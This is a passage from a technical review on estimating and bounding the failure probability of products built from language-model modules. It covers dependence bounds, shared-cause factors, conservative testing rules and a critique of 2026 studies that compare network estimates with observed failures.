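The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds use only each module's own success probability, and they hold for every possible form of dependence. If m modules succeed with probabilities s₁, s₂, … sₘ, then

max(0, s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest sᵢ

At the lower bound on system reliability, the modules' failures overlap as little as possible, so the system fails on as many demands as possible. At the upper bound, every failure occurs on a demand that the least reliable module also fails. Both cases are possible, so tightening the bounds requires more information.

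The bounds are often too wide to be useful. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* gives the example of four modules in series that each succeed 75% of the time. Their success probabilities add up to 3, and subtracting m − 1 = 3 leaves a guaranteed floor of zero. Under independence, the system would work 32% of the time. More reliable modules raise the floor, to 96% if each of the four succeeds 99% of the time.

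Redundant modules can't all fail together more often than the most reliable one fails, so the two modules above have a joint failure probability between 0 and 5%. In the running example, at most 0.052 + 0.065 = 0.117 of drafts are wrong, so the system's failure probability is between 0 and 0.117. The earlier limit of 0.113 relied on the retriever and generator failing independently. Both limits treat the estimated failure rates as exact.

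A different bound is available if every module has passed all its tests. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, start from the system's minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of module failures that stop it. Suppose the modules in one cut set fail together with probability q. Each test of any of these modules then fails with probability q or more, so n tests of them all pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ at most. If that is below 5%, the assessor can rule out this value of q at 95% confidence. The resulting bound is

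system failure probability ≤ ln(1/α) / N

where 1 − α is the confidence level and N is the number of tests in the cut set with the fewest tests. At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is about 3.

The running example has two minimal cut sets, the retriever with the checker and the generator with the checker. The first has 440 of the 500 module tests and the second has 100, so if all the tests had passed, the bound would be 3/100, or 0.03. If the team had instead run all 500 tests on the checker and all had passed, the bound would be 0.006. This is the same as from 500 complete runs without a failure, because the system can't fail unless the checker does. The 0.006 bound also requires planted errors to be as hard to catch as the product's own, which the team hasn't shown. Neither bound applies here, because the checker missed 4 errors in 40 tests.

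Oddly, the method can give a higher bound for diverse modules than for identical ones. With 3,000 passed tests spread evenly over three modules in a majority vote, the bound is 0.001 if the modules run identical software and 0.0015 if they don't. If two of the modules had only 100 tests each, the first bound would stay the same and the second would rise to 0.015. Bishop and Povyakalo assume that identical programs always fail on the same inputs, so a test of one copy counts for all of them. Two runs of a language model on the same input can give different answers, so an assessor should use the larger bound even for copies of one model.

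### The shared-cause factor

The assessor can narrow the range by making a judgement about how much the modules' failures overlap. The shared-cause factor, which engineers usually call the beta factor, is the fraction γ of the smallest failure probability that comes from a cause that defeats every copy at once. The remaining failures are assumed to be independent. In the version that Tunctürk and colleagues use, the calculation for two modules is

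shared = γ × the smaller of p₁ and p₂

restᵢ = (pᵢ − shared) / (1 − shared)

P(both fail) = shared + (1 − shared) × rest₁ × rest₂

For two modules that each fail 5% of the time, γ = 0.1 gives a shared part of 0.005 and a remainder of 0.045 for each module. The joint failure probability is 0.0070, nearly three times the 0.0025 expected under independence. Almost all of the increase comes from the shared part, so the accuracy of the result depends mainly on the accuracy of γ.

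For hardware, Bishop and Povyakalo give a typical range for γ of 0.01 to 0.3. If there are too few failure records to estimate γ, engineers can use a scoring sheet. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes one that grades a system from A (worst) to E (best) on eight features, including diversity, physical separation and testing. Each grade carries points, and γ is the total divided by 51,000, which ranges from 0.001 for straight Es to 0.3 for straight As.

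Bao and colleagues assessed reactor protection software that ran on several processors without any diversity. They expected shared failures to be a large part of the total, so they changed the weights and raised the maximum to 0.999. A system with an A for diversity and separation and a C for everything else scores 0.09 on the hardware sheet and 0.50 on the software sheet. They call the software version a preliminary solution, and its weights are judgements about which features matter, so its scores aren't measured values either.

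Values of γ for hardware don't carry over to learned components, because two copies of a language model have the same weaknesses from the start, while two pumps of the same design can wear out at different times. In the model-swapping experiment in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, the failure counts imply a γ of about 0.98 for two copies of one model and 0.89 for models from different vendors. Spoiled input may account for some of the overlap in failures, but the implied γ is still about 0.9 for two copies that worked in parallel. More reliable agents may have a different γ.

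The choice of γ strongly affects the running example. In the table, γ applies to the generator and the checker, their overall failure rates stay fixed, and the retriever is independent of both.

| γ | System failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0135 |
| 0.1 | 0.019 |
| 0.3 | 0.029 |
| 0.9 | 0.062 |

A team that used the top of the hardware range would report less than half the failure probability that γ = 0.9 gives.

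Using a single γ also assumes that the shared cause makes every module fail. That is too pessimistic if three checkers share a model but only two of them read the same passage. Bao and colleagues use a modified method that gives each shared cause its own group of modules and its own factor. For example, a checker might share 30% of its failures with modules on the same base model and 20% with modules that read the same passage, leaving half of them independent. This describes the system better, but the assessor has to justify more numbers. Tunctürk and colleagues propose estimating γ from how often agents disagree on new demands, which requires joint tests.

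### Doubt about independence

An assessor may find it easier to estimate how likely dependence is to be harmful than how strong it is. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, developed a method for this after talking to engineers who were licensing a protection system with two channels. The engineers had multiplied cautious failure probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² to claim 10⁻⁶ for the system, hoping that the caution in each number would make up for any dependence between the channels. Littlewood and Povyakalo objected that the caution and the dependence are unrelated, and that the engineers had measured neither.

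Their method asks for d, the assessor's probability that the channels fail together more often than independent ones would. The worst case consistent with this belief is

P(both fail) ≤ (1 − d) × p₁p₂ + d × the smaller of p₁ and p₂

With two modules that each fail 5% of the time and d = 0.1, the limit is 0.0073. This is close to the result for γ = 0.1, but γ is a share of the failures, while d is the probability that the dependence is harmful at all. If it is harmful, the formula assumes that the failures overlap completely.

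Complete runs without a failure can then reduce the limit. In one of their examples, each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and d is 0.1, so the limit is about 10⁻⁴. After 2,000 demands without a system failure, the limit falls to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ and the doubt to 0.036.

The number of failure-free runs required depends heavily on the initial doubt, d. With channel failure probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, supporting a claim of 10⁻⁶ for the system takes 43,667 runs if d is 0.10, but only 1,055 if d is 0.01. Few people could defend choosing one of these values over the other. Littlewood and Povyakalo found one experiment to guide the choice, in which a statistical test did not reject "not worse than independence" for 139 of 162 pairs of programs. They take the remaining 14% as an estimate of d, which is probably too low because the test can miss harmful dependence when the two programs rarely fail.

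For learned modules, the earlier experiments suggest a much larger d. If d is 0.9, the limit for the two modules is 0.045, only slightly below the 0.05 limit that requires no judgement. The method suits channels that engineers designed to fail differently, such as a language model paired with a database lookup.

### Testing pairs of modules together

Joint tests let the assessor replace a judgement about dependence with a measured limit. In *A Component-based Approach for Assessing Reliability of Compound Software*, Kristiansen, Natvig and Holone set a limit for how often a pair of components may fail together and test until they are confident that the true rate is lower. They assume that the assessor knows each component's failure probability and that one component's failure doesn't make the other's less likely. The probability that both fail must then lie between the product of their failure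 probabilities and the smaller of the two.

Their example is a phone service that helps people with dementia find their way home. It uses GPS to establish the user's position, with mobile networks and WiFi as a fallback. The two positioning components fail with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001, so they fail together with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001. For the whole service to work 99.99% of the time, the joint probability has to be below about 0.0001. The number of tests without a joint failure needed for 99% confidence depends on the prior:

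| Prior for the joint failure probability | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| None (classical test) | 46,557 |
| Uniform between the two limits | 51,793 |
| Concentrated near the lower limit | 951 |

The last figure seems to be an error, because the paper's formula gives more than 99% confidence with that prior before any testing. This makes the method's weakness even clearer, since an optimistic prior can produce high confidence on its own.

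Kristiansen and colleagues also advise first testing the pairs of components that don't pass data to each other, because they found that dependence matters far more in these pairs than in pairs that do. This rule doesn't suit a checker. In the running example, the generator and checker are the most important pair to test, but the rule would give them a low priority because the generator passes its draft to the checker.

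### Searching every joint distribution

The certificate in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* uses joint test results without assuming any form of dependence. It is a linear program, a standard type of calculation that finds the lowest or highest value of a sum under a set of constraints. For modules in series, it works as follows:

1. List every combination of success and failure. Four modules have 16 combinations, each with an unknown probability.
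2. From the test logs, calculate how often each module succeeds, how often each pair succeeds together and, if possible, how often each group of three does.
3. Put a confidence interval around each of these rates. The intervals are wide enough that all of them are correct at once with 95% confidence.
4. Consider every set of 16 probabilities that adds up to 1 and agrees with all the intervals.
5. Among these, find the one that gives the lowest probability of all four modules succeeding, and report that probability as the floor.

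If the intervals are correct, the true distribution is one of the candidates, so the true success probability can't be below the floor. The method therefore avoids the problem described earlier with fitted dependence models. For the two three-module systems with identical pairwise results, the floor equals the success probability of the less reliable system, ignoring sampling error.

The researchers tried the method on four agents that used the same model and ran on the same 717 missions. Using single and pairwise success rates, the floor on the probability that all four agents succeed was 0.2455. Including the four success rates for groups of three raised the floor to 0.4116 without any new tests. All four agents succeeded on 53% of the missions.

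Most of the remaining gap comes from the limited number of missions. If the measured rates were exact, the pairwise results would put the success probability between 0.508 and 0.557, and the triple results would narrow that to between 0.527 and 0.534. More missions would therefore raise the lower bound considerably, even though little uncertainty about the dependence remains.

The certificate still assumes that the missions are independent and come from a fixed mix. Correlated missions would make the intervals too narrow. As a check, the researchers treated the 717 missions as 478 independent ones, and the floor fell to 0.3847. The calculation doubles in size with each added module, so it suits a product with four modules but not one with fifty.

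For these 717 missions, a simpler option is to use the logged count of missions in which all four agents succeeded, which alone gives a 95% floor of about 0.50. The linear program is useful when no run covers all the modules, for example because one team tested the retriever with the generator and another tested the generator with the checker.

A similar calculation works for the running example. The system fails when the checker fails together with the retriever or the generator, so its failure probability can't exceed the sum of the probabilities of those two joint failures. Suppose the team tests the modules together on 400 questions. The retriever and checker both fail on 2, and the generator and checker both fail on 7. The system's failure probability is then at most 0.054 with 95% confidence. The whole system failed on at most 9 of the same 400 questions, and using that count directly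 lowers the limit to 0.039.

### End-to-end testing alone

Complete runs include whatever dependence the system has, so the assessor doesn't need to model it. If n runs pass without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/n, or 1% for 300 runs. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, calculate that a limit of 0.1% at 99% confidence takes 4,603 runs without a failure, or 6,636 if one of them fails. The contract-review benchmark mentioned at the start cost about $4,000 per document, so 4,603 runs at that rate would cost about $18 million.

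We should be less confident in these limits if the runs may not match real use or the judge may miss some failures. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, point out that it is hard to quantify how much less. In a network, the same problem arises for each module.

A team can also invalidate the test by repeating it until the system passes. A system that fails on 1% of demands passes a 300-run test about one time in 20, but ten separate attempts would give it about a 40% chance of passing at least once. Littlewood and Wright therefore count earlier failures even after engineers have fixed the fault. If the first failure in their 0.1% test comes on the 1,000th run, the repaired system must pass another 5,635 runs, which is more than the original test required. Their rule doesn't account for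 repairs that introduce new faults. This is a serious limitation for a language model, because a change to the prompt can affect answers that used to be correct.

Stopping as soon as the results look good causes a similar problem. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* describes a test that remains valid however often the team checks the results. To show that a system succeeds more than 99% of the time, the team starts with a score of 1. In one version, it multiplies the score by 1.01 after each success and by 0.01 after each failure. It can make the claim with 95% confidence once the score reaches 20, which takes 302 successes in a row. Another version uses 1.005 and 0.505 instead, which takes 601 successes in a row, but a failure only about halves the score.

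A network is unnecessary if the team only wants to know how often the present system fails and can do enough complete runs to support its claim. That is probably true of many language-model products, where an upper limit of 1% or 2% on the failure rate is enough and people can grade a few hundred answers. If the system in the running example fails on 1.35% of questions, 1,000 complete runs would give about 13 failures and a 95% upper limit of 2.1%. No method can get a limit that low from the existing module tests alone without assuming something about dependence.

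The network is still useful for questions that we can't answer directly from complete runs, such as which module to repair or what a new retriever would change. It can also help when the target failure rate is too low to test directly, but then the claim that the system meets it depends most on assumptions that the tests can't check.

### What to report

The failure probability should come with enough detail for someone else to judge when it applies. The following entries for the running example cover the minimum:

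| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Operational profile | The mix of questions in last month's log |
| Versions | The models, prompts and search index in use, with the test dates |
| Graph | The five-node network, with no retries and no interface failures |
| Assumed dependence | γ between 0 and 0.9 for the generator and the checker, with the retriever independent of both |
| Range | 1.35% to 6.2% of questions, based on mean failure probabilities |
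| Evidence that limits the range | No tests of the checker on the product's own wrong drafts |

The profile may need its own range. If m of M logged demands are of a certain type, Tunctürk and colleagues put that type's expected share between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight of the prior. When s is 2, a log of 20 questions with 4 long ones gives a range of 18% to 27%, while a log of 2,000 with 400 long ones gives almost exactly 20%. In their assessment, letting the share of simple substances vary from 5% to 35%, instead of fixing it at 20%, widened the system's range from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. The agents' test results still accounted for more of the width than the profile did, so further tests of the agents would have been more useful than a better usage log.

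An upper limit from testing should also be reported with its confidence level. Bishop and colleagues describe how assessors of the Sizewell B nuclear power station discussed a failure probability of 0.001 for the protection software without settling how confident they had to be in it. They warn against treating a high-confidence limit as certain. If an assessor is 99% confident that a failure probability is below 0.001 and knows nothing else, the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.011, of which the 1% doubt contributes 0.01, ten times the stated limit.

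Changing the assumed dependence can change which module adds the most uncertainty to the system estimate. In the uncertainty budget for the running example, which assumed independence, the checker accounted for 70% of the variance. With γ = 0.9, moving the checker's miss rate across its 95% interval changes the system estimate from 3.7% to 6.9%, while doing the same for the generator's error rate changes it from 2.2% to 11%. If γ is 0.9, a team that had only the independent estimate would therefore test the checker when it should test the generator. Testing the complete product means the team doesn't have to choose between modules. In a run of 300 questions, it would expect about 4 wrong answers if the failure rate is at the low end of the reported range and about 19 if it is at the high end.

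## How network estimates have compared with observed failures

A team can check a network's estimate of how often a system fails by running the system and counting the failures. Three studies from 2026 did something like this for products built from language models. All three are small, and Koorosh Aslansefat of the University of Hull is an author of each, so they don't count as independent confirmations. Most larger tests measure how well a network separates risky answers from safe ones, rather than how accurately it estimates the failure rate.

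### A majority vote on chemical hazards

The study by Tunctürk and colleagues comes closest to the method described here. Their system looks up the hazard statements that the European Chemicals Agency lists for a substance. One agent finds the agency's web page, a second turns the page into images, and a third reads the images and returns a code for each hazard statement. The researchers considered replacing the third agent with three models and keeping every code that a majority reported. They gave the models saved copies of the right pages and counted an answer as correct only if its codes exactly matched the agency's.

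Each model read nine pages ten times each, but three of Gemini's 90 readings were lost to server errors. The table's last column is based on the assumption that 20% of real demands have one hazard statement and 80% have more.

| | Failures, one statement | Failures, two or more | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 / 20 | 0 / 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 / 18 | 7 / 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
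| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 / 20 | 30 / 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated by the network | | | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, from the voted answers | 0 / 20 | 1 / 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The ranges for the single models come from the method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, so they reflect the choice of prior but not chance variation in the runs. The network estimate also depends on three assumptions: the models fail independently, the vote fails whenever two models fail, and the voting step itself fails on 0.1% of demands.

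The calculated and measured ranges overlap, but the calculated one is higher. Nearly all of the network's estimate comes from Gemini and Qwen failing together. If their failures were independent, this should happen on about 4% of the pages with several statements, but it never did, and the vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures. This doesn't refute the network's estimate, because if the vote really failed on 4.4% to 6.9% of those pages, 70 independent runs would still show at most one failure between 4% and 18% of the time.

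The good result also owed a lot to luck. Gemini's failures all came from one substance and Qwen's from three others. If Gemini's substance had been one of Qwen's three, which had a 3/7 chance, the vote would have failed on 8 of the 70 runs, and its overall failure rate would have been about 9%. Each model's failure count and the network's range would have stayed the same, so the range would have been too low.

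Comparing the vote with the best single model is more useful to a designer. GPT-5-mini alone has an estimated 69% to 99.5% chance of getting through ten demands without a failure, while the network's estimate for the vote is 53% to 70%. Voting protects a team that might otherwise have picked Qwen, but a team that already knows which model is best gains little or nothing from adding the other two.

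### What the sensitivity analysis covers

Tunctürk and colleagues had no measurements of the voting step's failure probability or of the shared-cause factor γ, so they varied both. These are some of the resulting ranges for the vote:

| γ | Voting step fails on 0.1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6% to 6.2% | 8.3% to 10.8% | 13.1% to 15.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.6% to 6.6% | 8.3% to 11.2% | 13.1% to 15.9% |
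| 1 | 3.6% to 7.2% | 8.3% to 11.8% | 13.1% to 16.4% |

The voting step matters far more than γ. If it fails on 5% of demands, the vote is no longer clearly better than Gemini alone.

Dependence can matter more than this formula shows. Here γ is a share of the strongest model's failure probability, and that model, GPT-5-mini, almost never fails, so even γ = 1 adds little. The vote is most likely to fail when Gemini and Qwen fail together, and γ can't represent a weakness that only those two share. If Qwen failed on every demand where Gemini failed, the vote would fail on at least 8.2% of demands, which is above the entire range for γ = 1 with a reliable voting step.

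The vote failed once, when it had fallen back to two models, a case the network leaves out. A server error had removed Gemini's answer for acetone, and one of the two remaining models omitted a code. Gemini lost 3 of 90 readings and Qwen failed on 43% of the pages with several statements, so the fallback alone should make the vote fail on about 1.4% of such pages. Adding it to the network would raise an estimate that is already higher than the measured rate. The network's estimate was close to the observed rate partly because it left out this cause of failure and overestimated another.

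### Nine substances or 270 readings

The ranges above were calculated as if every reading were a separate test, even though the failures cluster by substance. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found the same pattern on problems generated from templates, where a few input values caused most of a model's failures. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation, counting each substance as one test.

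With this count, the network's range for the vote widens to 4.8–41%, and the range for GPT-5-mini alone becomes 0.4–34%. The measured range for the vote is 0.4–32% if a substance counts as failed when most of its runs fail, or 12–40% if one failed run is enough. All of these ranges overlap, so nine substances are too few to tell whether the vote is better or worse than the best model. I trust these wide ranges more than the narrow ones because users will ask about new substances rather than the same nine.

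Tunctürk and colleagues call their comparison a consistency check rather than a prediction because the network's estimate and the measured range come from the same readings. The network uses each model's failures separately, while the measured range uses the same answers after the vote has combined them. If the nine pages were easy, both ranges would be too low but would still agree. The comparison tests only how well the network gets from the models' separate failures to the failures that remain after voting. A prediction would require fixing the estimate in advance and then testing it on new substances.

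The number has two other limits. The hazard classifications are public, so the models may have reproduced some of them from training data instead of reading them from the page. The test also skipped the first two agents. If the first agent found the wrong page, all three models would read that page, and voting could not correct the answer.

### A retrieval pipeline where any failure counts

Donaldson and colleagues estimated the chance that each individual answer was wrong. Their pipeline has a planner, an evaluator that judges whether the retrieved evidence is sufficient, and a generator. For the planner and evaluator, they drew ten more outputs for the same step and measured how much they differed from the one the pipeline had used. For the generator, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and took the probability it assigned to "yes". The network combined the three signals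 using the rule that the answer fails whenever any stage fails.

The evaluation used 200 questions from each of two benchmarks, StrategyQA and HotpotQA, on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.1-Nano. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher failure estimate than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between the estimated and observed failure rates across groups of answers with similar estimates.

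| | AUROC, generator alone | AUROC, network | Calibration error, generator alone | Calibration error, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

On StrategyQA, the generator's signal alone ranked errors slightly better than the network did with all three signals. On HotpotQA, the network ranked them slightly better. With 200 questions, differences of 0.01 to 0.03 are too small to show which is better on either dataset.

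The calibration results differ much more, and the strict rule explains much of the difference. Under this rule, the network's estimated failure probability is always at least as high as that of the stage most likely to fail. If three stages each get a failure score of 0.5, the network's estimate is 0.875. That is off by less than 0.08 on a benchmark where 80% of answers are wrong, but by nearly 0.48 where 40% are wrong. The models were much less accurate on HotpotQA, so the network may look better there mainly because a pessimistic estimate is closer to the truth when most answers are wrong.

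The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the estimates, supports this reading. On StrategyQA the network scored 0.48, while giving every answer a failure probability of 0.5 would score 0.25. On HotpotQA it scored 0.20 and 0.18. If 70% to 75% of those answers were wrong, giving every answer that rate as its failure probability would score 0.21 to 0.19, almost as well as the network.

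Donaldson and colleagues suggest learning a weight for each stage and recalibrating the generator's signal on separate questions. Both changes are probably needed, because the generator's own calibration error on StrategyQA was already 0.37 to 0.42.

### Confidence scores for an insurance workflow

Custers and Aslansefat compared a network's output with whether whole runs succeeded. In their system, a central program directs four agents that prepare insurance data, build a model of claims, review the work and explain the result. The network's evidence comes from the probabilities the language model assigned to the tokens it wrote. The final node has a success probability of 0.99 if the modelling, its review and the explanation all succeed, and 0.01 otherwise.

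They ran the workflow ten times with each of three language models, then once on each of 20 datasets in which they had planted problems such as missing values or wrong claim counts.

| Model | Successful runs | Network's confidence | Planted problems detected | Confidence on altered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8 / 10 | 0.73 | 9 / 20 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 / 10 | 0.55 | 13 / 20 | 0.56 |
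| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 / 10 | 0.60 | 18 / 20 | 0.58 |

Custers and Aslansefat label the confidence figures in their table "uncertainty", which would reverse the result. The figures must be confidence, because the one for the whole workflow is lower than any of the agents' separate scores, which lie between 0.81 and 0.92. Combining stages that must all succeed lowers the chance of success and raises uncertainty.

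The network's estimated success rate was therefore lowest for the model with the highest observed success rate and highest for the model that missed the most planted problems. The first half of that comparison is weak, because 9 successes in 10 runs is hardly different from 8. But the estimate for Llama 3.1 is also too low in absolute terms. If its true success rate were 55%, the probability of 9 or more successes in 10 runs would be about 2%.

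The results on the altered datasets are stronger evidence against the scores. The insurance models' prediction errors were 17% to 21% larger on these datasets, yet the network's confidence barely changed. With Qwen, the dataset with the most heavily corrupted claim counts got a confidence of 0.61, slightly above the average for normal data. This fits the earlier point that token probabilities measure how likely an answer's wording is, not whether the answer is correct.

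Custers and Aslansefat also varied the temperature. The network's confidence was 0.87 when all agents ran at a low temperature, 0.59 at a medium one and 0.43 when one agent ran at a high one. This confirms that the network responds to randomness in the text. They did not report the success rate at each setting, so the results don't show whether the network's confidence also tracks failures. This fits their description of the network as a monitor and not as proof that an output is correct.

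### Why the three results differ

| | Assumption about dependence | Evidence entered | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunctürk and colleagues | Models fail independently, with γ varied afterwards | Failure counts from tests | Codes exactly match the official record |
| Donaldson and colleagues | Stages fail independently, and any failure fails the answer | Spread of repeated outputs and the generator's self-assessment | Correct benchmark answer |
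| Custers and Aslansefat | Fixed links between stages, all of which must succeed | Token probabilities | Successful run of the workflow |

Only Tunctürk and colleagues entered observed failures into their network, and its estimates came within a few percentage points of the observed rate. The other two studies used signals from the language models themselves, and their estimates were sometimes off by 0.35 or more. I think better evidence explains most of the difference, but Tunctürk and colleagues also had an easier test, because the same runs supplied the evidence and the outcome.

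None of the three studies measured dependence and used the measurement in the network. A large error in the second or third study could come from the signals, the gate or the missing dependence, and the results don't separate these causes. The models were also small or old, and the distinct inputs were nine substances, 200 questions per benchmark and 21 datasets.

### Module scores and whole-system results

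*Atlas* (2026) tested the series formula, without a Bayesian network, as a way to choose between versions of a workflow. It ranked the versions by multiplying the separate accuracies of their stages, then compared this ranking with one based on the measured accuracy of the complete workflow. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.295 for a retrieval pipeline and 0.068 for a larger workflow. In each of three workflows, the formula's top five versions included none of the five that were actually best.

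The formula can also be badly wrong about the failure rate. *Planner-as-Router* (2026) studied eight methods of assigning each step of a task to a cheaper or a more expensive model. With one method, the separate accuracies predicted 77.5% success, but the complete workflow succeeded 25% of the time, so it failed 3.3 times as often as predicted. With expensive models at every step, it failed 1.27 times as often as predicted. The comparison comes from a small pilot with an acknowledged confound and covers only two of the eight methods.

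The paper attributes such gaps to failures that correlate along the chain, but overlapping failures lower the failure rate of a series system, so correlation alone can't explain the larger gap. Even if no two steps ever failed together, a workflow with a predicted success rate of 77.5% would fail at most about 26% of the time. This limit is approximate because the figures are averages over several tasks, but the observed failure rate of 75% is far above it. The steps must have failed more often inside the workflow than in their separate tests, probably because they received worse inputs. An assessor has to test each module on the inputs it will get in the workflow, because adding a common parent to the network can't correct for this difference.

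A workflow can also succeed when some of its modules fail. In *Imaging-101* (2026), an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs that reconstruct scientific images. On 22 tasks, its plan was sound but its code for the individual functions failed the tests. Under a strict any-failure rule, all 22 programs would fail, but 8 worked because the agent saw the errors when it ran the program and corrected them. On the seven tasks where the plan and the functions were both right, five programs worked. For this agent, the gate's success probabilities should therefore have been about 0.36 instead of 0 and about 0.71 instead of 1, though both estimates are rough because there were so few tasks.

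### Larger tests of ranking

Three other studies tested networks on many more systems, with links that don't always pass an error on. In *Before Agents Speak*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a noisy-OR network to predict which agents would fail before any of them had written anything. Its AUROC averaged 0.846 across four models and three benchmarks. Part of this score may come from the test design, since the researchers gave some agents irrelevant or misleading role descriptions, which are easy to spot in advance. Using the predictions to give the riskiest agent a more cautious role led to an average accuracy of 67.6%, compared with 63.5% for the best competing method, which needed the agents' answers first.

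Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, used a similar formula while the system runs:

P(answer is wrong) = 1 − (1 − u) × ∏(1 − αᵢrᵢ)

Here u is the agent's doubt about its own step, rᵢ is the failure probability of an incoming message, and αᵢ is how heavily the agent says it relied on that message. In one example, an agent summarised three solutions to an arithmetic problem. Its doubt about its own step was 0.10. It relied heavily (0.9) on two solutions with failure probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, and slightly (0.3) on a third with 0.05. The formula gives a failure probability of 0.47 for the summary, which was wrong.

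The study tested four models of up to 14 billion parameters in three arrangements. The formula usually ranked final answers better than the last agent's own uncertainty did, with a median improvement in AUROC of about 7%, but it did worse in some settings. The study also checked the links between agents directly, which is rare. When an incoming message was wrong, agents that reported the least reliance on it repeated the error 5% of the time, and those that reported the most repeated it 97% of the time. An assessor could use such counts to fill in a conditional probability table.

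In a noisy-OR network, a riskier message can never lower the estimated risk of the receiver's answer. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, removed this restriction by learning two effects for each exchange, one for a correct sender and one for a wrong sender. Either effect can be negative, so the network can represent a receiver that corrects an error. They tested the network on new questions in 27 settings, with models of up to 4 billion parameters. In 46 of 54 comparisons on two of the three benchmarks, it ranked errors better than a method that used only the receiver's text. On a benchmark it hadn't trained on, it showed no clear difference from the formula of Liu and colleagues in seven of nine comparisons.

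These studies are larger and their results are encouraging for monitoring, but AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates. Dividing every estimated failure probability by ten would leave it unchanged, so a network could have an excellent AUROC and still give a failure rate of 2% for a system that fails on 20% of demands.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) suggests a better way to test the probabilities. It represents an agent's run as a chain of states that ends in success or failure, estimates the chain from half of the recorded runs, and predicts what share of the other half will have succeeded after each number of steps. The largest error across seven systems was 5.3 percentage points. But the runs were simulated, and the researchers leave tests on real runs from coding and customer-service benchmarks for later. A team could test a Bayesian network in the same way by using module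 tests on one set of questions to estimate how often the complete product will fail, before counting its failures on another set.
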